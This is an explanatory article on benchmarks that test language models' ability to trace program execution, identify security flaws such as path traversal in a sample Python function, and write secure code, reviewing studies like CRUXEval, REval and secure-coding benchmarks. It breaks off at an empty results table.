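# Testing whether language models can follow code and instructions step by step in security tasks

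## What does following code and instructions step by step mean in security work?

Large language models learn from text that includes a lot of source code, so they can read programs as well as write them. Security analysts use them to review code for flaws that would let someone read, change or destroy data without permission. Much of this work involves tracing a value from where it enters the program, through assignments, conditions and function calls, to where the program acts on it. Analysts also have to follow the client's instructions. If the client asked for a list of flaws, they should provide the list and not rewrite the code. Researchers measure how well models do this work with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers.

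A nine-line Python function is enough to show what these tests ask. It belongs to an imaginary web application that lets people download files.

```python
1  def export(request, user):
2      name = request.args["file"]
3      kind = request.args["kind"]
4      if kind == "report":
5          name = clean(name)
6      path = BASE + "/" + name
7      if user.is_admin or kind == "report":
8          return read_file(path)
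9      return None
```

Here `request` holds whatever the visitor's browser sent, `user` is the server's own record of who has logged in, and `BASE` is the folder the application should serve files from. Assume that `clean` correctly strips from a file name anything that would lead out of that folder. The outcome then depends on who is asking and on the value of `kind`.

| Who asks | `kind` | Does line 5 clean the name? | Does line 8 read the file? |
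|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | "report" | yes | yes |
| Administrator | anything else | no | yes |
| Ordinary user | "report" | yes | yes |
| Ordinary user | anything else | no | no |

An uncleaned file name reaches line 8 only when the user is an administrator and `kind` is not "report". This happens because line 7 lets through a case that line 4 left uncleaned, which is easy to miss because lines 4 and 5 look sensible on their own, as does line 7. Deleting `user.is_admin or` from line 7 removes the flaw. A reviewer who only checks that the code calls `clean` somewhere will miss the flaw. One who notices that line 5 is optional and stops there will still reject the code after it has been fixed.

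### Naming the parts

The flaw has a number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list maintained by the non-profit organisation MITRE. *Common weakness enumeration (CWE)*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the list as a taxonomy for identifying the common sources of software flaws. MITRE released version 5.0 on 28 October 2026, and the list now holds 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

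The function `export` fits MITRE's *CWE-22*, path traversal. This entry covers programs that build a file path from outside input, intended to stay inside one folder, without neutralizing the parts of the input that can lead elsewhere. The usual cause is the sequence `../`, which on most operating systems means the folder above. MITRE's first example is a social-network page that joins a folder of profiles to a user name straight from the request, just as line 6 joins `BASE` to `name`. That page has no check, so anyone who knows the pattern will spot the weakness. In `export` the same join sits between two conditions, which makes the function useful as a test. Path traversal is fairly common. It ranks sixth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), and ten recorded cases appear in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used.

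Only an administrator can misuse `export`, so whether its flaw is a vulnerability depends on what administrators are allowed to do. MITRE notes that analysis tools may need tuning to drop or demote path traversal that only privileged users can exploit, since it may be "potentially valid behavior or, at worst, a bug instead of a vulnerability". MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability, and a vulnerability as a flaw that someone can exploit to harmful effect. It defines a control sphere as the set of resources and behaviours open to actors who share the same security restrictions. If the application's administrators may read every file under `BASE` and nothing else on the server, line 8 lets them out of their control sphere and the flaw is a vulnerability. If the same people run the whole server, the flaw is hardly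 more than untidy code. The nine lines don't show which policy applies, so anyone who turns them into a test question has to state it. We assume the stricter policy here.

Programs that search code for such flaws without running it rely on the concepts of sources and sinks, which MITRE's *CWE-501* explains in its notes on detection. Sources are the origins of input, and sinks are the destinations where data interacts with external components or a lower layer such as the operating system. The ones that matter for security are sources an attacker may control and sinks that can do harm. *Static Code Analysis*, a page from the archived wiki of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes the standard technique, taint analysis. The tool marks variables that hold user-controllable input, traces them, and flags any that reach a sink without being sanitized.

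In `export`, lines 2 and 3 are both sources. Line 3 is a source because the visitor chooses `kind`, and its value determines whether cleaning happens. This line is easy to overlook because `kind` never becomes part of the path. The sink is the call to `read_file` on line 8.

That call is also the kind of custom wrapper that a tool's default list of sinks tends to miss. Lin (2025), in *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis*, used a language model to fill such gaps. Given a function's signature and documentation, the model classifies the function as an untrusted input source, a sensitive sink or neither, and the majority answer over several prompts becomes the label. Such labels are necessary but not enough to find a flaw. A model could label everything in `export` correctly and still miss the flaw, because repairing line 7 doesn't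 change the labels.

Between source and sink there should be a sanitizer, here `clean`. In ordinary usage, a sanitizer is any code that checks or cleans data before it reaches a sink, and this broad sense is convenient for discussing benchmarks. Some sources use the term more carefully. NIST's *BF Data Validation (DVL) Bugs Class* distinguishes validating data, which means checking its syntax in order to accept or sanitize it, from sanitizing data, which means modifying it to make it well-formed. MITRE discourages using "sanitize" in the names of weaknesses because the industry gives it too many meanings. It uses "neutralization" as the general term for ensuring that data has the right security properties before use. A sanitizer can also be present but inadequate, as in a CWE-22 example where a filter removes only the first `../` and leaves the rest.

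A sensitive boundary is a place in code where trust or privilege changes. MITRE describes a trust boundary as a line through a program that separates untrusted data from data the program treats as trustworthy. Data should be validated before it crosses that line. In OWASP's *CRV2 AppThreatModeling*, a guide to working out how someone might attack an application, the analyst identifies entry points and the access rights that the application grants to outsiders, then draws data flow diagrams that highlight the privilege boundaries. In `export`, the sensitive boundaries are the two sources, the cleaning step on line 5, the access check on line 7 and the sink. The trust boundary is hard to see because the same variable can fall on either side of it. After line 5, `name` holds safe data on one route and raw data on the other, and a reader can't tell which from the variable's name.

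### Three skills and a question for each

Tracing a run means working out what a program does on a given input without executing it. For example, if `BASE` is "/srv/exports" and an ordinary user sends the file name "../keys.txt" and the kind "summary", what is `path` after line 6, and what does the function return? Answering requires working out a series of program states, each consisting of the values of all the variables at one moment of the run. After line 3, `name` is "../keys.txt" and `kind` is "summary". The condition on line 4 is false, so line 5 does not run. After line 6, `path` is "/srv/exports/../keys.txt", which an operating system would resolve to "/srv/keys.txt", outside the permitted folder. The condition on line 7 is also false, so the function returns `None`. If an administrator sent the same request, `name`, `kind` and `path` would have the same values after line 6, but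 the function would return the contents of a file that nobody should see.

To locate the boundaries, the model is given no particular input and must identify which lines take in data that a visitor controls, which line can do harm with it, and under what conditions the data reaches that line uncleaned. The answers are lines 2 and 3, line 8, and "when the user is an administrator and `kind` is not 'report'". The model has to consider every possible run, whereas tracing needs only one, but that doesn't make the task strictly harder. A model that has seen thousands of web applications may immediately recognise `request.args` as a source and still make mistakes working out the conditions.

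The remaining skill is following instructions. Suppose the request is to list the entry points, then report only the paths that skip cleaning, without editing the code. A correct response names lines 2 and 3, describes the one route on which an administrator gets an uncleaned name to line 8, and stops. A model that understands the code perfectly might still fail by reporting the flaw before listing the entry points, or by describing the harmless "report" route for completeness. It might also add a corrected version of the function, which many programmers would welcome but the request forbids.

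The skills overlap, because reporting only the paths that skip cleaning requires knowing which ones do. If a model lists the "report" route among its findings, it may have misread line 4 or failed to apply the word "only", and a grader can't tell which from the answer alone. The instruction is also slightly ambiguous. When an ordinary user asks for a "summary", the path also skips cleaning, but it never reaches the sink. Whoever writes the question has to decide whether that path counts, and should state the decision in the question.

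### Items, ground truth and exact match

A benchmark item consists of one such question, the code it refers to, a stored answer and a scoring rule. The stored answer, called the ground truth, is what the benchmark treats as correct. Its reliability depends on how the benchmark's builders obtained it. For the tracing question, they can run the function and record the result. For the boundary question, a run is not enough because it follows only one path through the code. They need an analysis tool or a human expert, and the mistakes of either carry over into the ground truth. OWASP lists high numbers of false positives among the weaknesses of static analysis tools, often because the tool cannot be sure of the integrity of data as it flows through an application.

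Some natural-sounding questions have no single ground truth. "Which line contains the bug?" is one. MITRE offers a vocabulary of four locations for analysing a flaw:

- the interaction point, where input comes in
- the crossover point, after which an expected property no longer holds
- the trigger point, after which the software can no longer prevent a violation of its security policy
- the activation point, where the violation takes effect

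In `export`, the interaction point is line 2, the trigger point is the call on line 8, and the activation point is inside `read_file`. The crossover point, which is what people usually mean by "the bug", is hard to pin down. Line 6 is the first to rely on a clean name, but a programmer could fix the function by making line 4 clean more or line 7 allow less, and each of those two lines is wrong only in combination with the other. Asking for the whole path avoids having to choose one line as the bug.

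Exact match scoring gives credit only if the entire answer is right. If the correct answer to "which lines are sources?" is lines 2 and 3, then "line 2" and "lines 2, 3 and 7" both score zero. This is harsh on nearly correct answers, but it makes random guesses less likely to succeed. A random guess on a yes-or-no question about `export` has a 1 in 2 chance of being right, while a random guess at which of nine lines are sources has a 1 in 512 chance, because there are 512 possible sets of lines.

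Exact match also gives no credit to answers that are better than the key. MITRE distinguishes relative path traversal, which uses sequences such as `../`, from absolute path traversal, which supplies a complete path from the top of the file system. Python's path-joining function discards the base folder when given an absolute path, but line 6 concatenates strings instead, so an absolute path stays harmlessly under `BASE` and only relative traversal works against `export`. Relative traversal has its own entry, CWE-23, and MITRE advises people who label real vulnerabilities to check whether a narrower entry like this fits better than CWE-22. A model that answered "CWE-23" would be following that advice but would score zero against the key "CWE-22".

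### The arithmetic of long chains

Tracing `export` takes seven or eight steps, but real programs take hundreds. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of how it did on the others, the probability of getting all *n* steps of a task right is *p* to the power *n*.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
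| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

A model that is right 99 per cent of the time at each step therefore completes a 100-step chain just over a third of the time, while one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time completes it about nine times in ten. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps. By the same formula, the chance of finishing a chain falls to one half when its length reaches about 0.69 divided by the error rate. That is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent, so cutting the error rate tenfold lets the model complete chains about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

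This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which may well be wrong. Errors may cluster in certain kinds of code. For example, a model might make no errors on half of its tasks and get 98 per cent of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy is 99 per cent per step, so the formula predicts success on 37 per cent of 100-step tasks. The model would actually succeed on 57 per cent, because it would complete all of the easy half and 13 per cent of the hard half. The formula can also overestimate success on long tasks if *p* was measured on short ones and accuracy drops as a task goes on.

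The formula also counts only chains in which every step is right, but a model can get a step wrong and still reach the right final answer. In the example of the ordinary user who asked for a "summary", a model that wrongly treated line 5 as having cleaned the name would get `path` wrong after line 6, but would still correctly answer that the function returns `None`.

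## How do these tests differ from tests of writing code?

Most benchmarks for models that work with code test how well they write it. *Surveying the Benchmarking Landscape of Large Language Models in Code Intelligence* (2025), a review of 142 papers from January 2020 to June 2025, counted 156 benchmarks covering 32 kinds of coding task, and 86 of the benchmarks were for code generation. In a code-generation test, the model gets a description and writes or repairs a program, and the graders usually run tests on the result. The questions about `export` instead start with a program that already exists.

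The best-known test of writing code is HumanEval, which researchers at OpenAI released in 2021. Each problem gives the model the opening of a short Python function and a description of its purpose, and the model writes the rest. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of problems on which a single attempt passes the tests. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real projects. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025), its 2,294 tasks are drawn from 12 well-known Python projects, using problem reports on the code-hosting site GitHub and the changes that resolved them. A solution often requires coordinated changes to several functions and files. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks.

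Both tests still influence which models people choose. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) list both among the tests that leaderboards rely on, and warn that small changes in a problem's wording can change how models rank.

A SWE-bench score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, runs code and manages its context. In *CWM* (2025), Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team tested its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model on SWE-bench Verified in several harnesses. The model solved 53.9 per cent of the tasks in the team's own harness and 37.6 per cent in Mini-SWE-Agent. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) gives this dependence as a reason to test prediction separately, with tools and code execution switched off.

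### What each kind of test can miss

| | Writing code | Questions about given code | Writing code, with security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model receives | a description, sometimes with a project to change | code and a question, often with an input | a description that usually leaves security out |
| It must produce | a program or a change to one | a value, a set of lines or a path | a program |
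| Graders decide by | running functional tests | comparing the answer with a stored one | running functional tests and checking for a weakness |
| Errors that go unseen | behaviour that no test exercises | wrong steps that end in the right answer | weaknesses other than those the check covers |

Suppose someone asks a model for a download function and gets the nine lines of `export`. Two tests are enough to run every line. In one, an ordinary user downloads a report, which runs lines 2 to 8. In the other, an ordinary user asks for something else and gets nothing, which runs line 9. The function passes both because neither test makes the administrator's request that exposes its flaw. A programmer thinking about downloads has no particular reason to try that request.

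Many code benchmarks don't check coverage, which is how much of the code their tests run. *Position: Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility*, a survey of 572 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025, found that nearly as many benchmarks lacked coverage checks in 2025 alone as in the previous ten years. Some of that must be because researchers now publish far more benchmarks, but recent benchmarks still have the problem.

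A passing program is also little evidence of how the model arrived at it. A safe `export` could clean every file name, check that the finished path is still inside `BASE`, or ignore the visitor's file name and look the download up in a fixed list. A model that always uses the list never has to follow `name` through a condition. Its code may well be better as a result, but its score is no evidence that it could find the flaw in someone else's version. A tracing question avoids this problem because the model can't replace the program with one that is easier to reason about.

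Sometimes a model's code is secure because the library it uses requires the safe option. Santos de Moura and colleagues looked at programs that verify the signature on a login token, where the secure version accepts only one named algorithm. Among programs that worked, 73 per cent were insecure in Go, 71 per cent in C and 4 per cent in Python. Almost every Python program named an algorithm because the Python library does not decode a token unless the programmer names one, not because the models reasoned more carefully in Python.

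Questions about given code also have a limitation, because they direct the model's attention. The questions about `export`, for example, point it to file names and access checks. Even if it answers them all correctly, only a writing test can show whether it would think of path traversal while building a download page for someone who never mentioned security.

### Do the two skills come apart?

The best evidence that they can is an ablation in *CWM*, an experiment that varied one training ingredient at a time. The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens (pieces of text), then on another trillion in four different mixtures. The three ingredients were pull requests (proposed changes to GitHub projects), execution traces (records of running Python code that list the local variables after each line), and logs of an AI agent fixing bugs with tools. The team then measured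 performance on SWE-bench Verified and on CRUXEval, in which the model predicts either a short Python function's output for a given input or an input that would produce a given output.

| Data added to training | CRUXEval, output | CRUXEval, input | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
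| Pull requests, traces and agent logs | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Training on traces raised output prediction scores by 29 points but left SWE-bench Verified scores unchanged. Training on pull requests added four points on SWE-bench Verified and none on output prediction. The team had assumed that teaching a model what programs do would help it write them.

The drop from 18.6 to 18.4 per cent is a difference of one task in 500. If each score came from a single pass through the tasks, two equally good models would often differ by two or three points through luck, so traces could have brought a small benefit that the test couldn't detect. The four-point gain from pull requests isn't far above the noise either. The 29-point gain in output prediction clearly is, but it's less surprising given that the traces covered more than 120 million functions and were practice for almost exactly what that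 test measures. Predicting an input from an output, a closely related skill, improved by only six points.

The team also measured CRUXEval straight after the extra trillion tokens, but SWE-bench Verified only after a further round of fine-tuning, which could have erased some of the effect. It left out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and that may be the stage where knowledge of execution helps. An agent working on SWE-bench can also run the code instead of tracing it. The ablation therefore shows that a small model can get much better at tracing without getting noticeably better at repairing software. It doesn't show whether tracing helps a larger model, or one with more training in how to use the skill.

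Comparisons across models seem to suggest the opposite. *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (2024) reports correlations of 0.724 and 0.772 between HumanEval scores and two measures of reasoning about a running program, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. These correlations are strong, but the two reasoning measures correlate more closely with each other, at 0.940. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, so HumanEval accounts for between 52 and 60 per cent of the variation in the reasoning measures, and each of those accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in the other. *CRUXEval* (2024) found a positive but weak correlation between HumanEval and output prediction among base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions.

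*CoCoNUT* (2025) compared the two skills problem by problem rather than model by model. It had a model solve HumanEval problems and, separately, trace the execution of a sample solution to each. Problems that were hard to solve were not noticeably harder to trace. Of the problems the model failed to trace, it also failed to solve about 20 per cent when it reasoned step by step, and 17 per cent when it answered directly. That overlap could easily be chance, because a model that fails to solve a fifth of all the problems will also fail to solve about a fifth of any group picked for an unrelated reason.

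These results can all be true. Larger and better-trained models tend to do better at most things, so writing and tracing scores would correlate across models even if the two skills had little to do with each other. Within one model, a problem may be hard because the idea is hard to find, even though the finished solution is three lines that are easy to trace. A loop over 500 items is trivial to write but tedious to trace. A HumanEval score is therefore a fair guide to whether a weak or a strong model will trace better, but a poor guide to which programs a given model will get wrong, which is what someone relying on a model to review a particular piece of code needs to know. The correlations come from models of 2024 or earlier, so the exact coefficients shouldn't carry much weight now.

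### Writing code that also has to be secure

Tests of secure code generation lie between the two kinds. The model can choose how to write the program, but the program must keep hostile input from doing harm, and the request usually doesn't mention security.

Graders can't test only for security, because a version of `export` that always returns `None` would never open a file and so would resist every attack. Measuring functionality and security separately isn't enough either. If 90 per cent of programs work and 30 per cent are secure, the share that are both could be anything from 20 to 30 per cent. Graders therefore usually use joint scoring, which counts a program as a success only if it passes both the functional and the security tests.

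Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, applied joint scoring to 150 real vulnerabilities. For each one, they removed code from the project at three scales: the affected functions, the whole files, or a large part of the source tree. This produced 450 tasks in seven languages. The model gets a specification of what the missing code should do, with no advice that steers it toward or away from secure code. Hidden functional tests check that the code meets the specification, and hidden security tests attack the running program.

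Many of the security tests the researchers inherited inspected the source text, so a program could sometimes pass by containing the right comment. Security experts rewrote both the functional and security tests with the help of a model. They kept a new set only if the vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security test, while the fixed code passed both. They also pasted the lines of the fix into the vulnerable code as comments and checked that it still failed the security test.

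Six models then attempted every task once, working as agents that could build and run the project. Depending on the model, between 73.6 and 91.3 per cent of the programs passed the functional tests. Claude Fable 5 had the best joint score, 25.1 per cent, and the others scored between 16.4 and 24.7 per cent. All six models produced working, secure code on only 19 of the 450 tasks, and none of them did on 252.

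These failures can look ordinary. In one attempt, the model Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a service that imports uploaded archives. It read eleven files, wrote its own checks, found and fixed a bug with corrupt archives, and passed all 14 functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because it used a parser that lets the uploaded file determine what kinds of objects the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the safe parser from the same library and passed.

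For three of the four models that Wu and colleagues retested, a good part of the failure on the 252 tasks came from not attending to security when nobody had asked for it, rather than from a lack of understanding. The retest added one sentence to each task, asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6-Sol's joint score rose from 24.7 to 46.2 per cent, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 gained about 16 and 17 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained one. Functional scores barely moved. Most tasks stayed insecure even with the reminder, so inattention can't be the whole explanation.

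Scores varied widely by type of weakness. In the main run, the models' joint score was 34.3 per cent on memory-safety tasks, where the defence is a local check such as whether an index lies within an array. It was 2.4 per cent on server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to an address the attacker chooses, and 0.7 per cent on tasks about exposing information. Wu and colleagues attribute this to policies that the specification leaves out, such as which data to withhold. The same problem arose with the administrators in `export`. Failing a model for breaking an unstated rule seems a little harsh, but its code still leaks data.

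When experts reviewed 120 failed attempts, they found that GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. Familiarity with public code normally raises the suspicion that a benchmark score is too high, but here it could lower the score. It might also help explain why joint scores for rebuilding a large part of a project matched or exceeded those for filling in a single function. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a gap leads a model to recreate the original design, whereas a model that builds a whole module chooses its own data flow and checks.

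Qwen3.8-Max, one of the six models, helped write the tests and specifications. It ranked in the middle, so there is no obvious sign of an advantage. Claude Fable 5 lost some attempts because Anthropic's content filter rejected them, so its score probably understates its coding ability.

### Does distance through the code matter?

If writing secure code depended on tracing, we might expect models to do worse when dangerous data passes through more functions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RealSec-bench* with 105 tasks from 30 Java projects. In each task the model writes one function, and the researchers counted the function-to-function hops between source and sink in the original vulnerability. About 35 per cent of the tasks had no hops, 21 per cent had more than three, and the longest path had 34.

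All five models scored low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best functional score on a first attempt, at 16.2 per cent, and no model reached 8 per cent on the joint measure, even with several attempts. Most attempts failed on functionality, before security was considered. The models date from early 2025 or before.

The models solved too few tasks to show whether scores rise or fall with the number of hops. GPT-4.1 had its best joint score, 5.7 per cent, on tasks with no hops. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored zero at one hop, Qwen3-235B reached 1.9 per cent at two, and scores tended to fall again from three. These percentages make sense only as shares of all 105 tasks, so 5.7 per cent is six solved tasks and 1.9 per cent is two. The groups also differ in size, which makes their scores harder to compare.

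A more basic reason to doubt that hops measure difficulty for a model writing code is that the model can often prevent the most common vulnerability in the tasks without tracing the data's path. That vulnerability, log injection, makes up 56.2 per cent of the tasks. It occurs when a program copies a visitor's text into a log with the line breaks intact, which lets the visitor forge entries. Someone asked to trace the path would have to follow every hop, but a programmer can often just remove the line breaks before writing to the log, whether the text came from the same function or through 34 others. Consistent with this, giving the models the functions on the vulnerable path often helped less than giving them functions with similar text. Wang and colleagues, however, attribute this to the narrower selection leaving out utility functions and other context that the models needed to write code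 that compiled.

Wang and colleagues judged security by scanning each program with CodeQL, a static analysis tool, and having language models review its warnings, rather than by carrying out attacks. When people checked 89 warnings by hand, 44.9 per cent were correct. Of those that remained after the models' review, 81.7 per cent were correct. But a program that triggered no warning counted as secure from the start, and static tools can miss many weaknesses. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, SecurityEval, in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18 per cent of a set of generated programs and manual review found it in 74 per cent. Running an attack avoids the false alarms but detects only what that attack can trigger.

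### Do newer models write safer code?

Santos de Moura and colleagues used CWEval, a set of 119 single-function tasks in five languages, covering 31 CWE entries. Each task has a functional test and an attack, and their prompts don't mention security. They compared 32 models from seven families over three successive versions, with 100 programs per task from each model, or 380,800 in all.

They report two scores. The first, func@*k*, estimates the chance that at least one of *k* programs works. The second, func-sec@*k*, estimates the chance that at least one both works and is secure. If *b* of the 100 programs for a task are working and secure, the second score for that task is

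1 − C(100 − *b*, *k*) / C(100, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. The functionality-security gap is func@*k* minus func-sec@*k*, averaged over the tasks.

If 80 of 100 programs work and 60 of those are also secure, the scores for a single attempt are 0.80 and 0.60, a gap of 0.20. For 50 attempts the gap is zero, because only 40 programs fail the joint test, so any 50 must include one that works and is secure. The single-attempt figure is closer to what a developer experiences, since most people accept one program rather than sort through 50.

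In every family, the newest version produced more code that was both working and secure than the oldest did, but no family closed the gap between its functional score and its joint score for function and security. For single attempts with each family's newest large model, the gap ranged from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Security can improve even when the gap persists. Google's functional score rose from 0.69 to 0.94 over three versions, and its joint score rose by about as much, so the gap barely changed.

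Progress was also uneven across weaknesses. Log injection remained close to its worst possible rate in every model family, which matters for interpreting the low scores on RealSec-bench, where it makes up more than half the tasks. Some newer models did worse than earlier ones. On one task, earlier models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek had used a plain text search, while the newest large ones treated the user's search term as a pattern to match, which lets a hostile pattern stall the program. OpenAI's newest models sometimes read beyond the end of an array, which GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had not done on these tasks.

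The gap between the share of a model's programs that work and the share that are also secure can vary widely between benchmarks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap is 13 points on CWEval and 64 on the Last Secure Code Benchmark, where 89.1 per cent of its programs worked and 24.7 per cent both worked and were secure. A higher failure rate is expected on the second benchmark because it has larger projects and its builders favoured vulnerabilities with complicated fixes. A claim that a model "writes secure code" therefore means little without the name of the test.

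Tests can also measure security judgement without asking the model to write anything. In TOSSS, the model sees two code snippets and chooses the safer one. An item based on `export` might pair the original with the version that lacks `user.is_admin or`. The code is fixed, as in a tracing question, and grading is simple, but random guessing would be right half the time. A model could also pick the repaired version because its access check looks stricter, without tracing the file name. The pair also suggests that one version is flawed, whereas a reviewer normally has only one version and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it.

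## Can models work out what a program does when it runs?

The best models now correctly predict the output of a short run about nine times in ten without executing the code. They do worse on long runs, and worse still when asked for the values of variables partway through. Security reviewers often need those intermediate values.

### Predicting outputs and inputs

*CRUXEval* set the pattern for these tests in 2024. Its developers had the model Code Llama 34B write about 102,000 short Python functions, each built around one of 69 standard operations on strings, lists and dictionaries. They ran the functions to record what each one returned, and threw out any that needed more than trivial arithmetic, imported other code or had effects beyond returning a value. They drew 800 at random from the rest, all between 3 and 13 lines long. They thought a good programmer could work out any of them in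 about a minute without notes.

The model answers two questions about each function, one about its output and one about its input. Any input that produces the stated output counts as correct, because the grader runs the function on the model's answer.

One function in the benchmark strips any "a"s from the end of a text, and then any "e"s. Given "xxxxaaee", GPT-4 answered "xxxx". The correct answer is "xxxxaa", because the text ends in "e", so the first step removes nothing and the second removes only the two "e"s. GPT-4's answer would have been correct if the function stripped the "e"s first. GPT-4 did find an input that gives "xxxxaa" when asked for one. Over the whole benchmark, it scored 63 per cent on predicting outputs and 67 per cent on finding inputs when it answered directly. When it worked step by step, it scored 81 per cent on outputs and 75 per cent on inputs.

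Those scores are now out of date. In a pilot reported in *Codoku* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the model GLM 5.2, working as an agent, solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks, each within five minutes. An agent can run the function, so a perfect score is not evidence that it can trace one. Researchers still use CRUXEval for models without tools. *More* (2026), for example, uses it as one measure of progress in training models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) reports that, contrary to earlier findings, suitably trained models can reliably predict what their own programs will output. A model trained both to solve contest problems and to predict outputs was worse at prediction than one trained only to predict outputs.

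Because agents can run a complete program, Li and colleagues made puzzles from incomplete ones, which can't run until the gaps are filled. The solver chooses variables, constants and operators so that the finished program follows a prescribed path and returns a prescribed value. Their toy example has eight gaps, and 6 of the 16,200 possible ways to fill them work. With tools and up to an hour per puzzle, Claude Opus 5 solved 77 per cent of the small puzzles and 50 per cent of the large ones, which average 133 lines. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 67 and 54 per cent. The puzzles require reasoning backwards from a result as well as forwards, so these scores aren't comparable with scores for output prediction.

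### Questions about the steps in between

A final output is only one fact about a run. *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* introduced REval, a set of 3,152 problems adapted from two code-generation benchmarks, with four questions about each run:

- Does a given line run?
- What are the value and type of a variable after that line?
- Which line runs next?
- What is the final output?

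The developers ran each program with software that recorded every line executed and every local variable, so the correct answers don't depend on anyone's judgement. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of 15 models, scored 88.4, 71.4, 57.7 and 82.6 per cent on the four questions. On average, the models predicted the final output correctly 61.8 per cent of the time, but the next line to run only 19.4 per cent of the time.

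REval also scores incremental consistency, treating each answer as dependent on the one before. A model earns 1 point for a problem if all four answers are right, 0.5 if only the last is wrong, 0.25 if the last two are wrong, and 0.125 if only the first is right. Any other pattern earns nothing. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 42.5 out of 100, and the average across all 15 models was 10.3.

REval's consistency score isn't always fair. In the earlier case of the ordinary user who asks `export` for a "summary", a model that gets `path` wrong after line 6 can still get REval's other three questions right, because line 7 follows line 6 whatever `path` contains, and the return value here depends only on `user` and `kind`. The model's consistency score is still zero. REval's developers preferred variables closely connected to the other questions, which should make such cases rarer.

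### One program, two inputs, four questions

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, from October 2026, uses harder programs and longer runs. Its 400 cases come from 371 programs. Most of the cases are hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, with 283 in Python and 35 in C++. The rest are 22 other contest programs in C++, 30 textbook algorithms in Python, and 30 inputs to one routine from the network-analysis library NetworkX.

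Each case has one input that makes the program run for a shorter time and one that makes it run for longer. The model has to predict:

- the final output on the shorter-running input
- the final output of exactly the same code on the longer-running input
- the values of a few variables at a checkpoint inside a loop, on the longer-running input
- the values of the same variables just after that loop ends

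For the checkpoints, the researchers inserted a few lines that print the variables and stop the program. They obtained every answer by running the code. They also checked that the longer-running input took longer in all three measurements, and that at least one of the variables changed between the two checkpoints.

Their published example is a contest problem about NAND, a logical operation on two bits that gives 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise. The program takes a string of bits, combines the bits in each unbroken stretch from left to right with NAND, and counts the stretches that come out as 1. This shorter version, with the variables renamed, computes the same count.

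```python
zeros, ones, total = 0, 0, 0
for bit in bits:
    if bit == "1":
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    else:
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    total += ones
print(total)
```

At the start of each pass, `zeros` and `ones` hold the number of stretches ending at the previous bit that evaluate to 0 and to 1. If the new bit is 0, extending any of those stretches gives 1, because NAND with a 0 always gives 1, and the new bit alone adds a stretch with the value 0. If the new bit is 1, extending a stretch flips its value, and the new bit alone adds a stretch with the value 1. The shorter input, 00110, takes five passes.

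| Bit | `zeros` after the pass | `ones` after the pass | `total` after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The program prints 9. The longer input, "01" repeated 501 times, takes 1,002 passes and gives 251,502. At the checkpoint inside the loop, after 501 passes, `total` is 63,250 and `ones` is 500. After the loop, `total` is 251,502 and `ones` is 2. The original program has a third variable to report, which equals `ones` at both checkpoints.

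These numbers can be calculated without going through all 1,002 passes. In the *m*th "01", the 0 adds 2*m* − 2 to `total` and the 1 adds 2, so the pair adds 2*m*. The total after *m* pairs is 2 + 4 + … + 2*m*, which equals *m*(*m* + 1). For 501 pairs, that is 501 × 502 = 251,502. For the checkpoint inside the loop, 250 pairs give 62,750 and the next 0 adds 500.

The inner checkpoint is easy to misread because the inserted code stops the program at the start of pass 502, before the loop body runs. A model that counts that pass as finished would get every value wrong, answering 63,252 for `total` and 2 for `ones`.

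The researchers tested four models without tools. They tested three of these both with and without reasoning, meaning the long working a model writes out before it answers.

| Model and setting | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
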